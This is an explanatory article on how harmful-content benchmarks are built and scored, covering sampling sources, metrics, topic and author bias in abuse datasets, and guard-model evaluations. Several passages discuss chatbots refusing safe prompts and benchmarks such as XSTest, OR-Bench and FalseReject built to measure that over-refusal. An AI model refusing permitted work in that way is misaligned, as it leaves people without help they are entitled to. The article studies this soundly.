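# Dataset construction in harmful-content evaluation benchmarks

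## What a harmful-content benchmark contains and how it is scored

A harmful-content benchmark is a collection of texts that researchers use to test software such as a filter that removes abusive comments from a website or a chatbot that should refuse certain requests. Each text is labelled harmful or safe according to the benchmark's own definition of harm, and most benchmarks include both kinds. A harmful text might be a racist tweet or a request for bomb-making instructions. Researchers run the software on every text, check its output, and publish the result as a score.

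*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), a review of open safety datasets for language models, found 144 published between June 2018 and December 2024, 59 of them in 2024. A filter's score depends partly on the texts it is tested on, because the same filter does better on easy texts, or on texts with a feature that reveals whether they are harmful, than on hard ones. The source of the texts therefore matters a good deal.

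### Two kinds of benchmark

The older kind of benchmark consists of labelled texts and tests a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, here harmful or safe. Research on abusive language, which developed around social media posts and website comments, relies on benchmarks of this kind. Newer benchmarks of this kind test guard models, the classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA that includes some of NVIDIA's models, describes the usual arrangement. An input guard checks the user's prompt before it reaches the main model, and an output guard checks the reply before it reaches the user. The second check is useful because an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful answer. Every text in the benchmark has a label,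 so scoring means counting how often the classifier's answer matches the label.

The other kind of benchmark consists of prompts and tests how a language model responds. A harmful prompt should get a refusal or some other harmless reply, and a safe prompt should get a useful answer. The replies can't be labelled until the model has written them, so they are judged afterwards, usually by a scorer, which is a judge model with its instructions, scale and threshold.

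*BeaverTails*, a dataset of questions and answers, has served both purposes. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on its labelled question-answer pairs. They also sent 140 harmful prompts, ten for each of 14 categories of harm, to four language models, and had human labellers, GPT-4 and their own classifier judge the replies. Other datasets have moved from one use to the other. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model, uses HarmBench and XSTest as labelled texts for a classifier, although both were designed to test refusals by language models. A figure of "90% on XSTest" could therefore mean that a guard model classified 90% of the items correctly, or that a chatbot answered 90% of the safe prompts.

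Seven datasets come up again and again in this field:

- Waseem and Hovy's tweets: Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, labelled 16,914 tweets, of which 3,383 are sexist, 1,972 racist and 11,559 neither.
- Wikipedia comments: Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, had crowd workers label 115,737 comments from English Wikipedia's discussion pages for personal attacks.
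- AdvBench: instructions that ask for harmful content, released with Zou and colleagues' 2023 work on automated attacks against language models.
- HarmBench: harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation, which *HarmBench* (2024) combines with a standard procedure for comparing attacks and defences.
- BeaverTails: 333,963 labelled entries, 55% of them harmful. Several people labelled each pair, so the number of distinct question-answer pairs is smaller, at 99,734.
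- XSTest: 250 safe prompts, many of them containing words that usually appear in harmful requests, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast.
- OR-Bench: a much larger, machine-written collection of safe prompts that look harmful enough to provoke refusals.

### The construction steps

Building a benchmark takes seven steps. The Wikipedia comments are a good running example because Wulczyn and colleagues documented them unusually well.

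1. Define harm. Wulczyn and colleagues had their labellers decide whether a comment contains "a personal attack or harassment". They tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. Waseem and Hovy wrote a list of eleven criteria instead, from using a slur to defending xenophobia. Such choices make datasets hard to compare. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), in *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, point out that some tweets in Waseem and Hovy's hate-speech categories would not count as hate speech under the definitions of two other research groups.

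2. Find or write candidates. *This is where the maker first chooses a source*, the place or process that examples come from. For Wikipedia it was the public archive of discussion pages, with 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015. Makers of prompt benchmarks more often write their own: Röttger and colleagues found that people had written about half of the 144 datasets by hand, in most cases the researchers themselves.

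3. Select. Nobody can pay for labels on 63 million comments. Wulczyn and colleagues took 37,611 at random and another 78,126 from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, picking five comments around each block. *This is a second choice of source*, and an easy one to overlook, since everything still comes from Wikipedia.

4. Label. At least ten crowd workers read each comment, and the majority view became the label. The workers had to pass a ten-question test first. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. That is normal for this sort of material, but it does mean that some of the "correct" answers are close votes.

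5. Mix safe with harmful. The maker settles how many of each to include and where the safe ones come from, *which is again a choice of source*. On Wikipedia the safe comments came out of the same two samples as the attacks. Someone who writes harmful prompts by hand has no such by-product and must get safe prompts from somewhere else.

6. Split. Wulczyn and colleagues divided their data at random in the ratio 3:1:1, for training, tuning and testing. Benchmarks made only of test prompts skip this step.

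7. Release. Waseem and Hovy published tweet identifiers and labels without the text, so later researchers had to download the tweets themselves. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, report that many of those tweets have since disappeared from Twitter. Two papers that both test on "Waseem and Hovy" may well have tested on different texts.

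*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds and found that only about a third took their items from a single source.

### Why random sampling seldom works

A random sample of texts from a platform resembles what people there actually write, but it contains few harmful examples because harmful text is rare. In the random sample from Wikipedia, 0.9% of comments were attacks, so labelling 37,611 comments, with more than 376,000 individual judgements, produced only about 340 attacks. The sample from blocked users was roughly twice as large and produced about 13,200. Wulczyn and colleagues would have had to label about 111,000 randomly chosen comments to collect 1,000 attacks.

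A few hundred attacks cannot cover the many ways people insult each other, and Vidgen and Derczynski warn that a classifier trained on so little variety is likely to learn the quirks of its examples.

Dataset makers have therefore turned to methods such as focused sampling, in which they collect by keyword, topic, page or author to find more harmful content than random sampling would. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the standard workaround for social media. Waseem and Hovy, for example, searched Twitter for terms they expected to turn up hate speech, retrieved 136,052 tweets and labelled about an eighth of them. Makers can also write harmful text themselves or have a language model generate it. Of the 102 datasets from 2023 and 2024 in Röttger and colleagues' review, 21 consisted entirely of machine-generated items.

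All of these methods produce harmful examples easily, but none produces a representative sample of the harm that people encounter. For example, one of Waseem and Hovy's search terms was the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. They noticed that viewers of the show had written many of the tweets in the sexist category.

### Recall, precision and the other scores

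Suppose a classifier reads 100 harmful and 100 safe texts, with these results:

| | Classified as harmful | Classified as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 80 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Safe examples | 10 (false positives, FP) | 90 (true negatives, TN) | 100 |

Four common scores follow from the table.

- Recall is the share of harmful examples that the classifier catches: TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 0.80.
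- The false-positive rate is the share of safe examples that it wrongly flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 10 / 100 = 0.10. Some publications give specificity instead, which is 1 minus this rate.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful: TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 90 ≈ 0.89.
- F1 combines precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 160 / 190 ≈ 0.84.

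F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is very low. If a dataset contains 100 harmful texts and a classifier flags one of them and nothing else, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.01. The ordinary average of the two is about 0.5, but F1 is about 0.02.

F1 is the usual headline number, but classifiers that make different errors can have the same F1. A second classifier that catches 95 of the harmful texts and wrongly flags 31 of the safe ones also has an F1 of 0.84, though it flags three times as many safe texts as the first. Artificial Analysis gives recall and specificity next to its average F1 for this reason. F1 also depends on the mix of texts. Vidgen and Derczynski give the example of a dataset that is 70% hate speech, where a rule that calls everything hateful achieves 70% precision and 100% recall. Its F1 is 0.82, nearly as high as that of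 the classifier in the table. On the balanced set of 200 texts, the same rule would get 0.67.

The remaining score, AUC, applies to classifiers that output a number instead of a verdict. Whoever runs such a classifier picks a threshold and flags every text above it. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually the false-positive rate too. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives a curve (the "receiver operating characteristic"), and AUC is the area under it. There is a simpler way to think of the same quantity:

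AUC = P(a random harmful example gets a higher number than a random safe one), with ties counting as half.

Suppose a classifier gives three harmful texts scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three safe texts scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful text has the higher score in eight of the nine harmful-safe pairs, so AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the best classifier in Wulczyn and colleagues' comparison reached 0.966. Researchers can calculate AUC without choosing a threshold, but a website that filters comments has to choose one, and a classifier with a high AUC can perform badly at a poorly chosen threshold.

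Benchmarks that test a language model's responses use simpler percentages, mainly the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful reply and the share of safe prompts that get a refusal. Both are necessary because a chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect result on AdvBench, which contains no safe prompts. XSTest and OR-Bench exist to detect this behaviour.

### Held-out tests and cross-validation

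A classifier learns from labelled examples and can do well on them simply by memorising. Researchers therefore hold some examples back from training and compute the score on those. Many hold back two sets. Wulczyn and colleagues compared eight designs of classifier, with 15 random combinations of settings for each, and used the development set to pick the winners. The best of 120 attempts will have had some luck, which is the reason for keeping a separate test set that plays no part in the choice. (The 0.966 above is a development-set figure, so it may be slightly flattering.)

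With a smaller dataset, setting aside a fixed portion is wasteful, so researchers often use cross-validation. They divide the data into *k* equal parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. They normally report the average score. Waseem and Hovy used ten parts, so in each round they trained on about 15,200 tweets and tested on about 1,700. Their F1 was roughly 0.74.

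A good score on held-out examples shows that the classifier has learned something that carries over to new texts, but not that it will work on texts from another source, because the held-out examples came from the same searches, platform and period as the training examples, and often from the same people. Only nine users wrote all of Waseem and Hovy's racist tweets, so a random split will put tweets by the same users in both the training and held-out sets. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Arango and colleagues in which classifiers with high cross-validation scores performed worse on other datasets.

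Once a prompt benchmark is public, its prompts can end up in the training data of later language models, and then they are no longer held out. Bean and colleagues warn that reusing old items makes this more likely.

### Validity

A score is valid if it supports the claim that someone makes from it. Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon, such as reasoning or harmlessness. They define construct validity as the degree to which the score is evidence about that phenomenon. A classifier with a high F1 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets can probably find more tweets like those. The claim that it can "detect hate speech" is much broader and depends on how hate speech is defined, how well those tweets represent the rest of it, and whether the classifier got its score by some shortcut. Bean and colleagues give harmlessness as an example of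 a phenomenon with no agreed definition. Of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed, 53% came with some evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

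## Where the harmful examples come from

Makers of benchmarks get harmful examples from five main sources: random samples enriched afterwards, searches of a platform, requests written by researchers, text generated by language models, and logs of real users. Many datasets mix several sources. Röttger and colleagues reviewed safety datasets and found that 34 of the 59 published in 2024 took some or all of their items from older datasets. A new benchmark can therefore easily contain examples from a source its makers never chose.

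### The five sources

Enriched random sampling starts with a random sample and adds texts from places where abuse is more common. Wulczyn and colleagues, for example, added comments by blocked users to their Wikipedia sample. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) describes a similar procedure for a 2018 Twitter dataset by Founta and colleagues, who began with random tweets and added negative ones containing a term from Hatebase, an online list of slurs. The added texts lean towards certain users or words, while the random sample covers whatever people happen to be talking about.

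Focused sampling, such as Waseem and Hovy's keyword search, does not start from a random sample. Kumar and colleagues (2018), for example, chose Facebook pages on subjects that attract abuse. This method finds a lot of abuse for the money spent (58% of the posts in their dataset are abusive), but the dataset's maker decides which topics it covers.

Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, searched without keywords by using pooling, a technique from research on search engines. They trained five types of classifier on each of five older datasets and ran all of them on a large random sample of tweets. Any tweet that at least one classifier scored above a threshold went into a pool, and people labelled a random selection from it. About 14% of the selection was hateful. For every 100 hateful tweets with a known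 hate word, they found 14.6 without one, compared with 10.4 in Founta's data. However, most of the older datasets came from keyword searches, so the classifiers were trained mostly on the kind of hate that such searches find.

Researchers who write requests by hand can include ones that rarely appear in public, such as requests for help with a weapon, but they can also overlook some kinds of harm. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) combines harmful requests from three datasets: 200 hand-written ones from HarmBench and the prompts of AdvBench and StrongREJECT. None of the three covered privacy or suicide and self-harm, so its researchers wrote 30 prompts on those topics. Hand-written requests also reflect how researchers imagine a malicious user would write.

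Language models can generate harmful requests in any quantity. The model Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored generated AdvBench's 520 prompts, though they are often taken for human work. Many are near-copies, and only 360 remained after researchers removed close duplicates from a combined collection that included them. Some benchmark makers now give the model source material. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) picked Wikipedia categories likely to contain harmful information and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write questions that the articles could answer. The resulting 987 questions leave out types of harm that didn't suit an encyclopedia, including privacy.

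Generated abuse also tends to be repetitive. *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (2025) compares toxic texts written by people and language models as training data for software that rewrites toxic text politely. The human texts contained 390 different insults, more than any generated set. One model, Qwen3-32B, used a single swear word over 15,000 times, more than twice as often as the most common term in the human data. The software worked best when trained on the human texts.

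Logs of real users are the rarest source. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,166 prompts that people typed into a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna over two weeks in 2023. About 7% were toxic. Classifiers built for social media did badly on these prompts. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity filter, caught 2.7% of the toxic ones at its recommended threshold. The instructions and questions people give a chatbot look quite different from insults in a comment thread.

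Even drawing examples from logs involves selection. Lin and colleagues used Perspective API to screen out prompts that it scored as very unlikely to be toxic, and counted those as safe without human labeling. In a trial this missed only one of 48 toxic prompts, but it would miss any toxic prompt that Perspective API scored very low. The users of one research demonstration are also an unusual group, and two weeks of their prompts will contain few examples of the most serious harms.

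### Explicit and implicit abuse

Abuse is explicit when it contains abusive words, as in calling someone a dumbass, and implicit when it works by other means, such as a stereotype, sarcasm or a joke. Remarking that one has never had an intelligent conversation with a woman is an example of implicit abuse. Researchers usually separate the two by checking each text against a list of slurs and swear words, which is a quick but crude method.

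Search terms largely determine whether a dataset's abusive examples contain slurs or swear words. In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) counted the abusive tweets without any such words in three Twitter datasets. They found only 22 among 1,430 in a dataset collected by searching for slurs from Hatebase, although this figure is partly circular because their own word list included Hatebase. They found 2,163 among 2,927 in a dataset collected with milder search terms such as "she is" and "gun control", and 2,292 among 4,965 in Founta's enriched random sample.

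This affects scores because classifiers are worse at detecting implicit abuse. Rahman and colleagues tested BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification, on their pooled tweets. Its F1 for hateful tweets, out of 100, was 47.8 among tweets with a known hate word and 26.7 among tweets without one. A gap in this direction is plausible, but the lower score is very rough because only 15 hateful tweets in the test set had no hate word, and BERT caught four of them.

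Prompt benchmarks vary in the same way, often without a record of it. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a benchmark in Kazakh, contains mostly direct requests about illegal goods, while its prompts on self-harm more often describe a distressing situation and leave the harm implicit. This difference in phrasing is unlabeled and may cause a model's scores on the two categories to differ. When prompts are generated, the instructions can determine how direct they are. Those for *SSP-Bench* (2026) call for direct requests of one to three sentences, with no role-play or hypothetical framing. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that AdvBench and HarmBench overuse overtly alarming phrases, such as "without getting caught".

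### Football words in the Waseem data

The argument that sampling can distort a benchmark's scores goes back largely to Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*. They compared six datasets, five named after their first authors and one after Kaggle, the competition website that hosted an enlarged version of the Wikipedia comments. To make the scores comparable, they reduced all labels to "abusive" and "not abusive" and ran the same simple classifier, FastText, on every dataset with ten-fold cross-validation. They reported macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 scores for abusive and non-abusive texts.

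| Dataset | Platform | Texts | Abusive | Sampling | Explicit share of abuse | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | 312,737 | 9.6% | enriched random | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta | Twitter | 59,357 | 14.1% | enriched random | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Razavi | various | 1,525 | 31.9% | enriched random | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner | various | 3,438 | 14.3% | focused | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Waseem | Twitter | 16,165 | 35.3% | focused | 44.4% | 80.5 |
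| Kumar | Facebook | 15,000 | 58.1% | focused | 32.7% | 70.4 |

F1 falls as abuse becomes less explicit, except on the Waseem dataset, where the classifier scored 80.5 even though less than half of the abuse is explicit. Waseem was also by far the most widely used of the six datasets, so Wiegand and colleagues investigated why the score was so high.

They ranked the words in each dataset by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word appears in abusive texts than chance would predict:

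PMI(word, abusive) = log [ P(abusive | word) / P(abusive) ]

In the Waseem data, 35.3% of tweets are abusive, so a word that occurs only in abusive tweets has a ratio of 1 / 0.353, or about 2.8. In Founta's data, the ten highest-ranked words were nearly all insults and swear words. In Waseem's, they included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". The search had collected many sexist tweets about women commentating on football and hardly any other tweets about football, so the word "football" alone was a strong sign of abuse.

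This is topic bias, where a subject predicts the label because of how the maker collected the data. The cooking show among Waseem and Hovy's search terms was probably another such subject. The other focused datasets had similar problems. In Warner's dataset, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive texts, although only 14.3% of all texts were abusive, and "Hollywood" was among the most predictive words. In Kumar's, common Arabic first names were strongly associated with abuse.

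Wiegand and colleagues then tested whether the classifier relied on such words. They trained it on the Waseem data and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most about 5% were, so its precision was about 7% at best.

Wiegand and colleagues also removed words from the dataset and repeated the cross-validation. F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7 without 25 topic words that had no obvious connection to abuse, and to 76.3 without Waseem and Hovy's 17 search terms. The 25 words are only about 0.2% of the vocabulary, so a drop of about six points is large. Most of the score remained, but they point out that they chose the 25 from only the 100 most predictive words and that other such words remained in the dataset.

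The dataset also has an author bias, meaning its harmful examples come from so few people that a classifier can recognise the writer instead of the abuse. One account posted 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts posted more than 70% of the sexist ones. (Rahman and colleagues, citing other work, put the first figure at 96%.) Two research groups had improved their results by giving their classifiers information about who wrote each tweet, but both had tested this only on this dataset, where it was bound to work.

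Finally, Wiegand and colleagues trained the classifier on each dataset and tested it on the other five. Classifiers trained on the other datasets scored between 59.2 and 64.8 on the Waseem data, compared with 80.5 for one trained on Waseem and about 39 for labeling every tweet safe. The classifier trained on Waseem scored between 53.0 and 61.7 on the other datasets. Classifiers trained on Kaggle and Founta did transfer well between those two datasets. The one trained on Kaggle scored 85.8 on Founta, only 1.5 points below the one trained on Founta.

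### Two sampling methods on the same platform

Differences other than sampling method could explain part of the gap in scores between the six datasets. The two best-scoring enriched random samples came from Wikipedia and Twitter, and the worst-scoring focused sample came from Facebook. The datasets also had different labellers and definitions of abuse, and merging the categories doesn't remove those differences.

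Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, therefore applied both sampling methods to the same material. They took the Kaggle collection of Wikipedia comments and, separately, 1.8 million posts from another platform, Civil Comments. From each they drew sets of 20,000 texts in two ways. For one they sampled at random, which amounted to enriched random sampling because the Wikipedia collection was already enriched and the other probably was too. For the other they took only texts containing words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". They trained and tested a standard classifier on each set and averaged over three draws. These are the F1 scores for abusive texts, with the abusive share in brackets:

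| Platform | Enriched random | Topic search |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65.6 (9.5%) | 52.0 (6.2%) |
| Civil Comments | 33.7 (8.1%) | 28.9 (9.3%) |

Within each row, the platform, labellers and definition of abuse are the same, and only the sampling method differs. The difference within a row therefore shows the effect of sampling, which is about 14 points on Wikipedia and 5 on Civil Comments. Between the rows, the gap is 32 points for random samples and 23 for topic searches. Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the text can matter more than how researchers sample it.

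That conclusion seems right for these two platforms, with some qualifications. The two collections differ in their labelling procedures as well as their writing, and the design can't separate the effects of the two. Razo and Kübler also put the difference between sampling methods at about one point, but the gaps in their own results for abusive texts are much larger. Topic also matters, since when they searched Civil Comments for "Trump" alone, 13.6% of the posts were abusive and F1 rose to 38.9, higher than for the random sample.

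Razo and Kübler also found a problem with the explicit-abuse figures. Wiegand and colleagues had used a list of almost 3,000 abusive words, and at least one of those words appeared in 77% of the Wikipedia comments that were not abusive. That list was expanded from a shorter one that includes "aloof" and "gossip". Using a list of 151 words they had checked by hand, Razo and Kübler classed about 64% of the abuse in the random Wikipedia sample as explicit, and 32% in the one from Civil Comments. The explicit share hardly changed between sampling methods on Wikipedia, so it can't explain the difference in scores there.

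These results do not show that the Waseem data is free of shortcuts. Razo and Kübler measured how hard each sample was for a classifier trained on the same kind of sample. They did not test whether a classifier trained on data from a topic search flags innocent texts about that topic, as Wiegand and colleagues did with the 500 football tweets. Razo and Kübler's broad list of topics was also unlikely to produce a dataset as lopsided as Waseem's, which has one main racist author. Focused sampling does not always create a shortcut, and when it does, the classifier's score may rise, as it did on the Waseem data.

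### Why guard models pass generated queries as safe

A comparison in *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar problem for language-model benchmarks. The paper presents a method for generating test queries on sensitive subjects. A language model first divides a subject such as self-harm into three levels of subtopic. In the version used for this comparison, it then names groups of people likely to ask about each area, such as researchers or healthcare professionals, and writes queries that combine a subtopic with a group.

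Rashid and colleagues gave three guard models the resulting self-harm queries, along with a human-written set and a set that a language model had generated from a simpler prompt. They counted the share that each guard classified as safe:

| Guard model | Human-written | Simple generated | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29.61% | 35.63% | 72.95% |
| B | 13.69% | 11.25% | 56.35% |
| C | 40.33% | 2.00% | 47.13% |

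Guard Model B let through 13.69% of the human-written queries and 56.35% of the NodeSyn ones. Machine authorship can't explain the gap, since the same guard let through only 11.25% of the simple generated queries. Rashid and colleagues conclude that the NodeSyn queries are harder because they express harm more subtly, and the guards miss it. They have some evidence for this, since four chatbots also gave more unsafe replies to the NodeSyn queries than to the human-written ones. For one chatbot, the rate rose from 1.93% to 9.89%.

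Alternatively, many of the queries may be safe, in which case the guards were right to pass them. The prompt for writing them calls for queries that reflect "the unique concerns and language" of each group, but not for harmful content. The prompt for the simple generated set, by contrast, calls for a query that will test a safety filter. Human reviewers checked that the queries were relevant to self-harm, but a relevant query can be harmless, such as a nurse's question about a patient's earlier injuries.

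The chatbots' replies don't settle the question. The automated judge could mark a reply as unsafe for not saying where to get help, and a factual answer to a researcher might well leave that out. When the guard models read the queries together with the replies, they flagged between 0.56% and 4.21% of the NodeSyn pairs. The human-written set is also an odd comparison. Rashid and colleagues cite a paper on detecting suicidal thoughts in social media forums as its source, so it probably consists of forum posts, which are unlike what people usually ask a chatbot.

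A rough calculation shows how many safe queries it would take to explain the gap. Suppose that a share *s* of the NodeSyn queries is safe, that the guard passes all of those, and that it passes the harmful ones as often as it passes the human-written queries. For Guard Model B:

*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.1369 = 0.5635, so *s* ≈ 0.49

About half the queries would have to be safe. The same calculation gives 62% for Guard Model A and 11% for Guard Model C, but the three estimates should agree because all three guards read the same queries. They could agree if the guards also flagged some safe queries by mistake, but then at least 62% of the queries would have to be safe and Guard Model C would have to flag about half of those. That is possible, but a mixture of subtle harmful queries and safe ones seems more likely.

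To find out which queries are harmful, people could judge each one against a written definition of harm, without knowing which set it came from. Rashid and colleagues could then recalculate the pass rates for the harmful queries only. Until then, 56.35% is the share of queries that Guard Model B passed, which may be well above the share of harmful queries it missed.

### From a search to a claim about detection

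Researchers often argue or imply that a classifier detects a type of content if it scores well on examples they found by searching for that content. For hate speech, this argument needs four premises.

1. *The examples labelled as hate speech really are hate speech.* For tweets this is mostly reasonable, because people read each one after the search. The best objection is that labellers react to the same words that the searchers used. Yin and Zubiaga found a tweet in Founta's data that crowd workers had labelled hateful although its author was using a slur in a friendly way. In a dataset whose makers had told the labellers not to judge by single words, similar tweets did not get that label. Clear instructions therefore help. The premise is much weaker for generated examples if nobody has checked whether they are harmful.

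2. *The hate speech in the dataset resembles hate speech elsewhere.* A search only finds what matches it, and a search for slurs finds almost no implicit abuse. One answer is to narrow the claim to "detects hate speech that contains slurs". That is a perfectly good claim, and a useful one for a website where most of the abuse is of that kind, but titles and abstracts seldom put it that way.

3. *The classifier recognises the hate speech and not something that happens to accompany it.* The football words and the single racist author are the obvious objections. A defender could reply that F1 fell by only six points without the 25 topic words, and that part of this loss may be legitimate, since "football" carries some of the meaning of a sexist remark about a football commentator. But removing the words leaves the authors' habits and other telltale topics in place. The test on 500 new tweets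 doesn't depend on anyone's choice of words to remove, and the classifier failed it badly. For the Waseem data, this premise is false.

4. *The safe examples resemble the safe texts that the classifier will meet in use.* This is easy to overlook, because someone who searches for hate speech is not thinking about safe texts. Yet most of the 500 football tweets were ordinary remarks about sport, and the classifier flagged them because it had seen so few like them in training. More sexist tweets would not have fixed that. It needed more safe tweets about football.

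## Where the safe examples come from

A classifier's false-positive rate is the share of a benchmark's safe examples that it wrongly flags, so it depends only on those examples. The same classifier can have a rate of 1% on one set of safe texts and 40% on another. A chatbot's refusal rate on safe prompts can vary in the same way. To interpret either rate, readers need to know what kind of safe text it was measured on.

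### Four kinds of safe example

The easiest source of safe examples is ordinary text from an unrelated corpus. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three guards partly on the 805 everyday instructions in AlpacaEval, a collection normally used to compare how well chatbots follow instructions. Ordinary text is plentiful and nearly always safe, but little of it is close to the line between safe and harmful. It may also differ from the harmful examples in style or length, so a classifier could separate the two without judging harm.

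Other safe examples are left over from the search for harmful ones, such as the tweets that Waseem and Hovy labelled neither racist nor sexist. Leftovers come from the same platform as the harmful texts and often share their topics, so they are harder to distinguish from harmful texts than everyday instructions would be. But a leftover is not necessarily safe. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) excluded Waseem and Hovy's "neither" tweets from a test set because some of them are abusive in other ways.

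A third kind is the hard safe example written by a person. Hard safe examples resemble harmful text in wording or topic, and XSTest's safe prompts are the best-known collection. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) give the example of a question that uses the word "kill" to mean ending a computer process. A classifier that relies on alarming words will flag it. Such prompts are slow to write by hand and become outdated. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider XSTest too simple for that year's leading models.

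Language models can write hard safe examples too. OR-Bench contains about 80,000 prompts, which according to Zhang, Xu and colleagues came from a single round of prompting. PolyGuard starts from harmful texts instead. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, gathered more than 150 safety policies from fields such as social media, finance and law, extracted over 1,000 rules, and had language models with little or no safety training write texts that break each rule. They then had each harmful text rewritten as a safe one that keeps the topic but reverses the intent. For example, if the harmful text asks how to hide a trade based on inside information, the safe version might ask how to report one.

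FalseReject has the most elaborate procedure. A language model extracts the people, places, objects and ideas from prompts in eight older datasets, including HarmBench, XSTest and OR-Bench. A second model, the generator, uses these to write a prompt that looks unsafe but is harmless. Another model judges whether the prompt is safe and gives its reasons, which the generator uses to make the next attempt more convincing. Four chatbots also answer each prompt, and it moves on to the final check only if at least one refuses. In that check, another model confirms that the prompt is harmless. This produced about 16,000 prompts, and human annotators reviewed the roughly 1,100 that make up the test set.

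### How the mixture sets the rate

Most safe sets contain both easy and hard texts. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary safe texts and 40% of hard ones. If a share *h* of the safe set is hard, then:

false-positive rate = 0.01 × (1 − *h*) + 0.40 × *h*

For a set of 1,000 safe texts, the formula gives these results:

| Hard texts | Ordinary texts flagged | Hard texts flagged | False-positive rate |
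|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9 | 40 | 4.9% |
| 500 | 5 | 200 | 20.5% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 400 | 40.0% |

The classifier is the same in every row, but raising the share of hard examples from a tenth to a half quadruples its false-positive rate.

F1 also changes. If the benchmark includes 1,000 harmful texts and the classifier catches 800 of them, its F1 is 0.87 with 100 hard texts in the safe half and 0.80 with 500. Someone who saw only the two scores might well conclude that they came from different classifiers and that the second was worse at finding harm.

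A single rate also doesn't show which kinds of text a classifier gets wrong. On the set with 100 hard texts, another classifier that flags 5% of ordinary texts and 4% of hard ones would have a false-positive rate of 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.9%, the same as the first. The first is the better choice for a website with mostly ordinary comments, because it makes a fifth as many mistakes on them, but the second is better for a forum for survivors of abuse, where harmless posts often mention violence.

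### Safe comments about editing Wikipedia

Even in a large and carefully made dataset, the leftover safe comments can be unevenly spread across topics. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko studied an enlarged version of the Wikipedia comments, with about 144,000 safe comments and 15,000 toxic ones. They used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to assign each comment to one of 20 topics. After reading the top words for each topic, they judged eleven to be specific to Wikipedia and not obviously connected with abuse. These included citing sources, deleting articles and laying out pages.

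The eleven topics accounted for 58% of the safe comments but only 18% of the toxic ones. The same topic model assigned 21% of the ordinary tweets in Founta's data to these topics. A classifier trained on the Wikipedia comments can therefore learn that talk about editing articles is safe, which is correct but helps little with classifying tweets.

To measure the effect, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained BERT on the comments and tested it on tweets from Founta's and from Waseem and Hovy's data. They then repeated this twice, first without the safe comments on the eleven topics (about 84,000 of them) and then without any comments on those topics. The table gives the percentage of tweets that each version classified correctly:

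| Test tweets | Trained on everything | Without safe Wikipedia-specific comments | Without any Wikipedia-specific comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Hateful (Founta) | 62 | 67 | 65 |
| Sexist (Waseem and Hovy) | 26 | 30 | 28 |
| Racist (Waseem and Hovy) | 35 | 40 | 32 |
| Ordinary (Founta) | 96 | 97 | 97 |

When trained without the safe Wikipedia-specific comments, BERT caught more of every kind of abuse and flagged fewer ordinary tweets. Normally, a change that makes a classifier catch more abuse also makes it flag more innocent texts. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko saw this normal pattern when they removed safe comments at random, so the improvement must have come from which comments they removed. Macro-averaged F1 on Wikipedia stayed at 0.89, so more than half of the safe comments had evidently contributed nothing to that score.

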